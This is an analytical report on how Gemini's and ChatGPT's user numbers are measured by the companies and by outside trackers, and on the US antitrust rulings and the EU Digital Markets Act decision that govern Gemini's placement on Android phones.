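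The Next Web also wrote that Gemini reached a billion monthly users ten weeks after ChatGPT "on the identical measure". But its date for ChatGPT, 3 June, appears to come from a Sensor Tower estimate that covered only the mobile app. The ten weeks are therefore the gap between that estimate and Google's announcement about Gemini.

### Was Gemini growing faster?

Even if Gemini was behind in August, it seemed to be catching up. ChatGPT took five months to grow from 900 million weekly users to a billion, while Gemini took about six months to grow from 750 million monthly users to a billion. The Next Web called this the weak point in its own argument.

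| Date | Gemini app, monthly users | ChatGPT, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 350 million | 500 million |
| July and August 2025 | over 450 million | 700 million |
| October 2025 | over 650 million | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 750 million | 900 million |
| July 2026 | 950 million | 1 billion |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| September and October 2026 | over 1 billion | 1.2 billion |

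From March 2025 to February 2026, ChatGPT and the Gemini app each added about 400 million users by their companies' own measures. ChatGPT added most of its new users in the first half of that period, and then its growth slowed. The Information attributed the slowdown to stronger competition and a backlash against OpenAI's GPT-5 model, according to PYMNTS.

Between October 2025 and July 2026, ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users, or about 20 million a month. Over about the same time, Gemini gained roughly 300 million monthly users, one and a half times as many. The claim that Gemini was growing faster in mid-2026 is therefore well supported.

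Gemini's growth in monthly users doesn't seem to have come entirely from people who tried it only once. Pichai said its daily users tripled in the year to July 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by a little over 40% between August 2025 and July 2026, so Gemini was also gaining frequent users at a faster rate, though from a much smaller base.

The Next Web compared Gemini's gain of 50 million users in a fortnight with ChatGPT's gain of 100 million in five months. Google spokesperson Alex Joseph said Gemini had passed a billion users the week before the announcement, tbreak reported. But the July figure may already have been several weeks old when Pichai gave it, and a fortnight is too short to establish a trend.

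The pattern reversed after August, at least in the published figures. ChatGPT grew from a billion weekly users at the end of July to 1.2 billion on 29 September, or about 100 million a month. Subtracting all 35 million users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, in case OpenAI had added them to the count since July, still leaves a gain of about 80 million a month, twice Gemini's average pace between February and August.

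Some of ChatGPT's increase may be seasonal, because many students were on holiday in late July and back at school or university by late September. Gemini may also have gained users in September, from returning students and from the removal of Google Assistant, but Alphabet's figure of "over 1 billion" would not show any such gain.

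## What do outside measurements show?

Several firms without access to AI companies' own records estimate how many people use AI assistants. Their estimates support the companies' reports that Gemini has grown quickly and that ChatGPT is still ahead, but they do not confirm Google's total. Sensor Tower's most recent published estimate was 662 million monthly Gemini users in May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Google reported over 900 million that month.

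The firms measure different things. Sensor Tower and Apptopia model app use, Similarweb estimates website visits, Comscore records what a panel of volunteers do on their devices, and pollsters ask people what they have used. Most of these methods have trouble measuring use of the Android overlay, because a person can use it without opening the Gemini app or visiting a website.

### App-activity models

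Sensor Tower estimates totals for the whole population by applying models to the observed activity of a consumer panel, data from the app stores and other companies' data. If 3% of its panel in a country opened an app in a month, and the country had 100 million similar phone users, a very simple model would estimate 3 million monthly users there.

Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had roughly 810 million monthly users worldwide in November 2025, about 6% more than in August. BusinessGhana reported that Gemini's users rose by around 30% over the same three months. Sensor Tower (2026) estimated that ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users in May 2026, faster than any mobile app before it.

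The billion covers only ChatGPT's mobile app. Sensor Tower also publishes a wider count, "True Audience", which its *State of Web 2026* defines as a brand's app users, mobile web visitors and desktop web visitors, with duplicates removed. If the method works, someone who uses Gemini in the phone app and on a laptop counts once.

Monthly user counts can be much larger when they include the web as well as the app. Claude's app had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app ever to reach 1 billion users*. Sensor Tower's estimate for May, which included the web, was 245 million, more than four times as many.

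Gemini's 662 million almost certainly comes from the wider count too. Tech Newsday gives it alongside the 245 million for Claude and more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT. Dividing each figure by the market share published with it (27.7% for Gemini, 10.3% for Claude and 46.4% for ChatGPT) gives the same total of about 2.4 billion. That total presumably counts a person who uses two assistants twice, so 27.7% is not Gemini's share of all AI users.

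Under the definition of True Audience, someone who uses Gemini only by holding down the power button and speaking to the overlay is not a web visitor, and is an app user only if Sensor Tower treats the overlay as part of the app. The firm can evidently detect this kind of use, since it has estimated it for the United States, but the definition does not establish that the 662 million includes these people.

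Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) credits Gemini's growth in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea partly to "strong Android integration". If Sensor Tower's audience count leaves out the overlay, it misses some of the use that this integration produces.

Sensor Tower also estimates that ChatGPT's users spent about 215 minutes a month with it, Claude's about 120 and Gemini's about 100, according to Huang. ChatGPT therefore leads Gemini by more in time than in users, as it did in the query figures from the 2025 court case. Adding overlay users would probably lower Gemini's average further, because tasks like setting a timer by voice take a few seconds.

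Apptopia, another app-data firm, reports that Gemini's market share rose from 14.7% to 25.2% in the year to January 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 69.1% to 45.3%. Nolan (2026) cites these figures in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, but does not specify which countries they cover, or whether the shares are of users, downloads or time.

Apptopia and Sensor Tower agree fairly well on Gemini's share but not on Grok's. Apptopia gave Grok 15.2% in January. 林 (2026), in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, reported that no assistant outside the top three had as much as 5% in Sensor Tower's figures for May. Grok may have lost users in between, and Sensor Tower's figures include the web, but a threefold difference is a reason not to treat any one firm's estimate as exact.

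A tracker that follows only the Gemini package on Android can be even less accurate, because most of the software that runs Gemini is in the Google app. Similarweb ranks Android apps by current installs and active users over 28 days, and at one point it ranked Gemini 432nd in the United States across all categories. An app that Google says has hundreds of millions of users should rank far higher, even though many of them live in other countries. Similarweb most likely credited much of Gemini's use to another app or missed it.

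### Website traffic

Similarweb is better known for estimating website traffic. According to 林, ChatGPT received 55.7% of worldwide visits to generative AI sites in October 2026, Gemini 24.2% and Claude 11.5%. Gemini's share had been 13.6% a year earlier.

These are shares of visits, and one person can make many. Sensor Tower, which also measures websites, starts a new visit when someone returns after more than 30 minutes of inactivity. Under that rule, a student who uses Gemini at 9:00 a.m., 9:10 a.m. and 3:00 p.m. makes two visits.

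The same number of visits can come from audiences of very different sizes. Nolan reported that Gemini's website passed two billion monthly visits in January 2026, according to preliminary Similarweb data. About 65 million people visiting once a day would produce that total, and so would 500 million people visiting four times a month.

Website data also excludes phone apps, as 林 points out, so it misses most of the use that comes through Android. Neither website data nor Google's total for the Gemini app includes AI Mode.

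Web traffic can miss most of a chatbot's growth. Between November 2024 and November 2025, ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times while its weekly users roughly tripled, according to *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI suggested that people had moved from the website to the app.

The same problem affects Gemini's apparent decline in 2026. Its share of web visits peaked at about 27.8% around May, then fell to 25.6% in August and 24.2% in October. Over those months, Google's count of monthly users rose from over 900 million to over a billion.

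Gemini's use can grow while its share of web visits falls, because its share falls whenever rivals grow faster. ChatGPT added hundreds of millions of monthly web visits between May and October, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). If total traffic to AI sites grew by more than 15% in that time, Gemini's visits increased even as its share shrank. New users who arrived through Android would not appear in the web figures.

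Gemini's web share is lower in the United States than worldwide. International Business Times reports that it had 16.5% of American visits in October, slightly more than Claude's 14.8%. The two look almost equal in American web traffic, but Google and Sensor Tower both put Gemini's users at several hundred million, and Sensor Tower puts Claude's far lower.

### Comscore's panel

Comscore, which measures audiences for advertisers, tracks how a panel of people use their devices. According to its method description, it has panels for desktop computers, mobile devices and home internet routers, and weights the results to represent the wider market. For some assistants it also records prompts and responses, so it can count prompts as well as users.

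Its main finding is that in the United States, Gemini's share of prompts across seven assistants rose from 17% to 30% between January and June 2026. Over the same period, ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50% and Claude's rose from 2% to 11%.

Rijo wrote that Comscore had not disclosed panel sizes or margins of error for these figures, but *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (Guaglione, 2026) puts the panel at between 500,000 and 1 million people. In a panel that large, chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 13 percentage points. A bigger worry, as with Sensor Tower's panel, is that people who care about privacy may stay out of the panel and use different assistants.

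Comscore's analytics chief, Smriti Sharma, told Guaglione that overall use was growing and that ChatGPT had a smaller share of a larger total. But ChatGPT's desktop conversations fell 31% in three months, from 244 million in March (Comscore, 2026) to 168 million in June (Keys, 2026, in *Comscore*).

The end of the school year may explain part of the decline, and Gemini also slowed in early summer. If students make up more of ChatGPT's desktop use than of Gemini's, comparing January with June exaggerates Gemini's lasting gain. Figures for October or November would be a better test.

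Gemini's growth over a full year is harder to attribute to seasonal changes. Keys reported that its desktop conversations rose about elevenfold, from 8 million to 89 million. Google's count of daily requests grew more than sevenfold in the year to May. The two figures cover different countries and devices, but both show requests growing much faster than users.

Comscore's counts of people are more confusing than its counts of prompts. It published two sets of figures for American desktop visitors in March 2026, about two weeks apart:

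| Assistant | Unique visitors, release of 18 May | Visitors, release of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.86 million | 87 million |
| Gemini | 10.66 million | 30 million |
| Copilot | 5.02 million | 44 million |

In the ranking that Comscore (2026) released in May, Gemini had twice as many visitors as Copilot, but in the June release it had a third fewer than Copilot. Comscore doesn't explain the change in either release. The June figures may be larger because they include people who came across an assistant inside another product. This is a guess, but it would fit the almost ninefold increase for Copilot, which Microsoft has built into Windows and its Edge browser.

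If this is right, Comscore has the same difficulty measuring Copilot use that Google's definition creates for Gemini. Either assistant can rank higher, depending on whether a firm counts use inside other software.

An assistant's share of prompts can also differ from its share of visitors in the same month. Comscore reported that ChatGPT had 50% of prompts in June 2026 but reached about 69% of the people who visited any assistant. Many of those people also used a rival, so the assistants' shares of visitors can add up to more than 100%.

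### Surveys

Survey researchers don't need to determine which app handled a request. People who talk to the Android overlay can report that they used Gemini, if they know they did.

In late 2025, Epoch AI and the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked Americans which AI services they had used in the past week. About 35% of registered voters said ChatGPT and 24% said Gemini. The poll therefore found about seven Gemini users for every ten ChatGPT users, a higher ratio than any of the trackers found. It covered only adults in the United States, so it can't confirm or contradict a worldwide total.

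Such a poll relies on people to recognize and remember which product they used, which limits what it can show. Someone may read an AI Overview above a list of search results and remember it as Gemini, especially since a Gemini model wrote it. The poll would then count Gemini users whom Google leaves out of the app's total. People have more chances to make this mistake as AI Overviews become more common. Guaglione reported from Comscore's data that they appeared on 39.4% of Google desktop searches in June 2026, up from 25.8% in July 2025.

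People can also make the opposite mistake and not realize they are using Gemini. Dan, who sets a kitchen timer by voice every evening, may still think he is talking to Google Assistant. He would then say no if asked whether he uses Gemini, even if Google counts him as a monthly user.

Epoch AI's results suggest that the wording of a question affects how many people report using AI. In November 2025, 38.9% of voters said they used AI tools at least once or twice a week, but 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women said they had used at least one AI tool in the past week. Some of the difference comes from occasional users who used one that week. Some may come from people who don't think of themselves as users of "AI tools" but say yes when asked about a particular product.

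A pollster could reduce the confusion by asking separately about the Gemini app, AI answers in Google Search, and the assistant that opens from the phone's power button. Even then, some people who use the power button wouldn't be sure which assistant answered.

### Comparing the methods

Dividing Gemini's result by ChatGPT's puts the different units on one scale:

| Source of the data | Date and area | Measure | Gemini | ChatGPT | Gemini as a share of ChatGPT |
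|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI poll | Late 2025, United States | Voters who used it in the past week | 24% | 35% | 69% |
| Apptopia | January 2026, area not given | Share of the app market | 25.2% | 45.3% | 56% |
| Comscore, May release | March 2026, United States | Desktop visitors | 10.66 million | 33.86 million | 31% |
| Sensor Tower | May 2026, worldwide | Monthly users, app and web | 662 million | over 1.1 billion | 60% |
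| Comscore | June 2026, United States | Prompts | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Similarweb | October 2026, worldwide | Website visits | 24.2% | 55.7% | 43% |

ChatGPT leads in every row. Gemini does worst where the data covers only computers or websites. It does best in the poll, which is also the earliest measurement and the only one that doesn't depend on detecting an app or a web page. We would expect this pattern if many people use Gemini mainly on their phones, some of them through the overlay. The pattern doesn't prove that they do, because the rows also differ in date, country and unit, and confusion with Search could have raised Gemini's result in the poll.

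The trackers also show large gains for Gemini between early 2025 and mid-2026. The evidence that it kept gaining after that is weaker. Similarweb's data shows Gemini's web share falling since May, and the latest results from Sensor Tower and Comscore date from May and June, before Google announced a billion monthly users.

### Why is Sensor Tower's estimate below Google's?

In May 2026, Sensor Tower's estimate of Gemini's users was lower than Google's own figure by at least 238 million, or about 26%. The firm might undercount users of every assistant, or it might miss something particular to Gemini.

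ChatGPT's figures support the second explanation. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February and a billion in July, so it probably had around 950 million in May. Sensor Tower's monthly estimate of more than 1.1 billion is about 16% higher, roughly the difference we would expect between a weekly and a monthly count. Sensor Tower's November 2025 estimate of 810 million monthly users fits less well, because it is barely more than the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in October. That estimate may have been too low, or it may have left out people who used only the website.

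Sensor Tower estimates that monthly users rose 180% for ChatGPT and 170% for Gemini in the year to November 2025, according to BusinessGhana, so both nearly tripled. OpenAI's weekly users also roughly tripled over about the same time. But Google's count for Gemini rose sevenfold, from 90 million in October 2024 to over 650 million in October 2025.

Sensor Tower therefore tracked ChatGPT's growth well but missed more than half of the growth Google reported for Gemini. The switch from Google Assistant could explain the gap if Google counted the users it moved to Gemini and Sensor Tower didn't. Any products Google added to its count during the year could also explain it.

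Duplicates, which Sensor Tower tries to remove, are a weaker explanation for the gap. More than a quarter of Google's monthly users would have to be duplicates to account for all of it. OpenAI's count may also include duplicates, but it shows no similar gap.

Ordinary error could also explain part of the difference, since Sensor Tower's figures are modelled and have no published margin of error. If its Gemini estimate were 10% too low, the true number on its definition would be about 736 million, which still leaves a gap of more than 160 million.

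The main cause is therefore most likely a difference in whom the two companies count. Google probably includes people who reach Gemini through Android without opening the app or the website, and Sensor Tower probably leaves most of them out. Neither company has confirmed its part of this explanation. Extending Sensor Tower's American estimate to the whole world would test it. If the explanation is right, the number of people who use Gemini only through Android's system features should be close to the 240 million difference between the two counts.

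## What agreements and rules govern Gemini's placement?

In January 2025, Google began paying Samsung to preinstall the Gemini app and to make Gemini open from the phone's side key and voice command. For devices sold in the United States, a court has since limited such deals to one year and barred Google from demanding exclusivity. Google may still pay for default placement. By August 2027, Google must let rival assistants in the European Union use the same Android features as Gemini. Google is challenging both sets of rules in court.

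### The Samsung agreement

Google's payments to Samsung for Gemini app installs became public in April 2025, when Peter Fitzgerald, Google's vice president of platforms and device partnerships, testified in the US search antitrust case. Nylen's *Google paid Samsung 'enormous sums' for Gemini AI app installs* cited court testimony that Google paid an "enormous sum of money" every month.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) later described the agreement in detail. It applies worldwide, began on 1 January 2025 and runs to the end of 2027, with an automatic renewal for 2028. The companies can leave it once a year. Samsung earns money only on phones and tablets that meet these conditions:

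- A new device comes with the Gemini app in Samsung's app list, either in alphabetical order or next to the Play Store.
- On a device already in use, the app sits at the end of the list.
- A long press of the side key opens Gemini by default.
- The voice command, "Hey Google" or "Hey Gemini", also opens it by default.
- A device that is powerful enough includes Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone itself.

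Google pays Samsung a fixed monthly sum that depends on usage targets, a bounty for each activated device, and a share of Gemini's subscription and advertising revenue on those devices. The court redacted all the amounts. Gemini carried no advertising at the time of the hearing, so Samsung would receive advertising revenue only if Gemini later added ads.

The usage targets give Samsung a reason to get people to use Gemini as well as install it. To set them, the two companies must have agreed on how to measure use. That measure is not public, and it may differ from the one behind Google's figure of a billion users.

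The agreement took effect while the app was growing fast, between the October 2024 and March 2025 figures in Google's court exhibit. It could have added users quickly because it covers phones that people already owned. But Google was also moving people from Google Assistant to Gemini in those months, and the exhibit doesn't show how many users had Samsung phones.

### Other phone makers and rival assistants

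Google made three smaller deals with Motorola. In June 2024 it paid Motorola to promote Google services, including Gemini, on Razr and Edge phones. Motorola could not use that money to market rival assistants. Under another agreement that month, Motorola put the Gemini app on the home screen of four models, a more prominent place than Samsung's app list, and Google paid Motorola a bounty for Gemini subscriptions. A third deal funded Gemini marketing during 2025. All three have passed their end dates, and the court's 2025 findings can't show whether Google renewed them.

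Shortly before the April 2025 hearing, Google also loosened older contracts, telling Motorola, AT&T and Verizon that they could preinstall rival AI assistants without losing their share of Google's search revenue.

Rivals had won some placements by then, but the court described none that matched Gemini's on Samsung phones. Perplexity, an AI search company, got its app preinstalled on new Motorola phones, but the app was not on the home screen and had no voice command. Samat, a Google executive, testified that Motorola would also have its own assistant, MotoAI, which would open from a dedicated button and include Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. OpenAI had partnerships with Apple and T-Mobile, among others.

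ChatGPT led the US market without comparable placement. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the market in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini. Those figures are from just before the Samsung agreement began, so they don't show its effect.

### Why a search case covers AI assistants

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search through exclusive agreements with browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers. By the time he decided on remedies, AI chatbots had become a threat to ordinary search engines, so he wanted to stop Google from using its dominance in search to dominate AI too.

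Google wanted to keep the right to require phone makers to distribute Gemini if they licensed Google Maps or YouTube. It argued that nobody had shown it had market power in AI assistants. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta replied that a remedy can cover conduct "of the same type or class" as the illegal conduct. He reasoned that a ban covering only Search would defeat its own purpose if Google used the same tactics for Gemini.

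Some of Mehta's findings support Google's side. He found that the market for AI products was highly competitive, with many new companies, and that Google's models had no distinct technical advantage. He also accepted that chatbots had not replaced search engines. But the two overlap, since people can use either to find information, and he did not think he had to wait for a second monopoly before acting.

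He limited the rules to AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics, such as the Gemini app. The Justice Department and the states had proposed a definition that he thought too broad. It would also have covered the AI features in Gmail, Drive and Photos.

### What Google may still pay for

Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years, Google may not do any of the following for devices sold in the United States:

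- make a phone maker take Gemini in order to get the Play Store or any other Google app
- pay a phone maker or carrier, or license an app to it, on condition that it keeps rival AI products off its devices
- make payment for one Gemini placement depend on another placement, on the same device or a different one
- sign or keep an agreement for Gemini's placement that lasts more than a year

Google may still pay to have Gemini preinstalled or set as the default. The Justice Department and the states had asked Mehta to ban such payments, but he declined for now because he expected a ban to harm third parties. He also refused to order choice screens, which would let people pick from a list of competing products.

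Suppose Google pays Samsung to have Gemini open from the side key of a new phone. Samsung could sell the voice command on the same phone to OpenAI, and Google could not withhold the side-key payment in response. A year later, Samsung could offer the side key to OpenAI as well.

Google argued that longer contracts were fair if its partners could leave every year. Judge Mehta disagreed because Google's partners tended to renew their search contracts without seriously considering an alternative. With a fixed end date, rivals know when to prepare a bid. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) expected AI companies in particular to benefit.

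The Samsung agreement has the structure the judge rejected, a three-year term with a yearly exit. Google pays Samsung only if the app, the side key and the voice command all meet Google's conditions. On the terms described in court, the agreement could not have continued unchanged for phones sold in the United States after February 2026. The judgment doesn't affect the agreement in other countries. A billion users is about three times the US population, so most Gemini users almost certainly live outside the United States.

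The judgment contains similar rules for browsers and for Apple's products. If Google paid Apple to make Gemini the default AI product in Siri, the agreement would have to end after a year and let Apple promote rivals. Kershen, a law student at Vanderbilt University, has examined whether an exclusive deal to build Gemini into iPhones would conflict with the rulings. The rule about defaults may not apply to a Siri that runs on a model based on Gemini, because Siri is still Apple's product.

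One clause lets Google combine Search, Assistant and Gemini in a single Android app package if the phone maker can disable the ones it doesn't want to license. Much of Gemini on Android appears to run inside the Google app, so without the option to disable Gemini, a phone maker that wanted only Google Search might have had to accept both.

### The appeals

Both sides have taken the case to the federal appeals court in Washington. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 antitrust enforcers asked the court to uphold the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states want to ban Google from paying to be a phone's default search engine. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults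 with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling itself. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's central argument: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws."

Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeals were therefore still undecided at the start of December.

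If Google wins, the limits on Gemini would probably disappear too, because they exist only as a remedy for the search monopoly. It is less clear how a win for the states would affect Gemini, since their reported request concerns payments for search.

### The EU decision on Android

The US judgment regulates the agreements Google can make with other companies. The EU decision deals with Gemini's ability to do things on an Android phone that a rival assistant can't, even if the owner installs the rival and prefers it.

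Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital platforms, Google must give other companies free access to the Android features that its own services use. The European Commission, which enforces the law, opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what this means for AI assistants. It proposed measures in April and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) puts Android's share of users in the EU at 60%.

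The Commission acted while the market was still open to competition. The think tank Bruegel (2026) called the case the first important test of whether the EU would use the law to stop one company from taking over consumer AI services.

The table follows the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which lists 11 features. For five of them, Google may require a rival to get a certificate showing that it meets privacy and security standards.

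| Android feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certificate allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation handle | Open after a long press | No |
| Voice command | Respond to its own wake word, even when the screen is off | No |
| App data stored on the phone | Search the data that the owner and the apps agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions based on what the owner is doing | Yes |
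| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration with apps | Carry out tasks such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate an app in the background, as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as screen brightness | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Use them with the same performance as Google's services | No |
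| Other on-device models | Run its own models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the owner uses another app | No |

Google must provide most of this in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Draft terms for the certification scheme are due by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May 2027.

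Android owners can already replace the default assistant. Under the decision, Google also can't reserve these features for the default, so someone could keep Gemini on the phone's main shortcut and still call another assistant by voice.

Phone makers can still preinstall apps, choose the defaults and charge for both, so the decision does not restrict Google's payments to Samsung. If Google pays to make Gemini the default, European buyers will still find it on new phones, but a rival they install later will work much better than it does now.

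### Google's objections

On 29 September 2026, Google confirmed that it had appealed to the EU's General Court. It argued that the Android decision and a separate order to share search data would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

Google's most specific warnings concern sharing search data with competitors, which is a separate issue from letting users open an assistant by voice. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's warning about the order to share that data. Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026) describes Google's fear that rivals could see people's private searches.

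The Android features carry their own risks, because an assistant that can read the screen, listen through the microphone and operate other apps could do serious harm if its developer were careless or dishonest.

The Commission had already answered this concern in July. People will decide which assistants to use and which features each one can access, and EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies. Google can also take measures to protect Android if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. The certification scheme covers several of the most intrusive features, including screen automation. It does not cover live access to the microphone and camera, for which rivals must meet the same consent conditions as Google.

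Some critics think the Commission conceded too much. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that the decision's certification requirement gives Google back some of the control that the April draft had taken away. The Commission did limit that control. Independent third parties will take part in certification, Google can't add commercial conditions, and each application must get an answer within four weeks. Rivals also won't need a certificate for the home button or the voice command, the two features that matter most for reaching new users.

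Google could also comply by removing Gemini features. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google's Integration of Gemini* (2026) argued in June that withdrawing the Android integration from the EU would be easier than building access for everyone. Gemini in Chrome is already unavailable in EU countries, though EU rules may not be the reason. If Google removed the overlay from European phones, it could lose monthly users who never open the full app.

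### What the rules change for Gemini's user count

Each rule affects some of the ways people come to Gemini and leaves others alone:

| Route to Gemini | Devices sold in the United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Preinstalled app | Google may pay for it, for up to a year at a time | Phone makers may still sell the placement |
| Default on the side or power button | Google may pay for it, separately from other placements | Phone makers may still sell the default, and rivals gain the home button |
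| "Hey Google" | Google may pay for it, separately from other placements | Rivals can have their own wake words |
| Switch from Google Assistant | No direct limit | No direct limit |
| Gemini in Chrome on a computer | No direct limit | Outside the Android decision |

The switch from Google Assistant to Gemini may have been the largest of these routes, and neither set of rules would have prevented it. The US bans mainly concern deals with other companies, and Mehta rejected a general ban on Google favouring its own products. Google can therefore put Gemini in its own browser and Pixel phones, and replace Google Assistant with it.

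None of the published user figures measures the effect of these rules. Google doesn't break down its total by country or phone maker, so it wouldn't show a change among Samsung owners in the United States. Gemini's share of American prompts in Comscore's panel rose sharply in the first half of 2026, as the judgment took effect. The limits didn't stop Gemini from growing there, but it might have grown faster without them.

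The EU decision can't have affected the August milestone, because Google doesn't have to open the features until 2027. Even then, the monthly total may barely change, because someone who starts using ChatGPT by voice every day but asks Gemini one question a month still counts as a monthly Gemini user. The change would appear sooner in the number of daily users or requests in Europe, but Google doesn't publish either figure.
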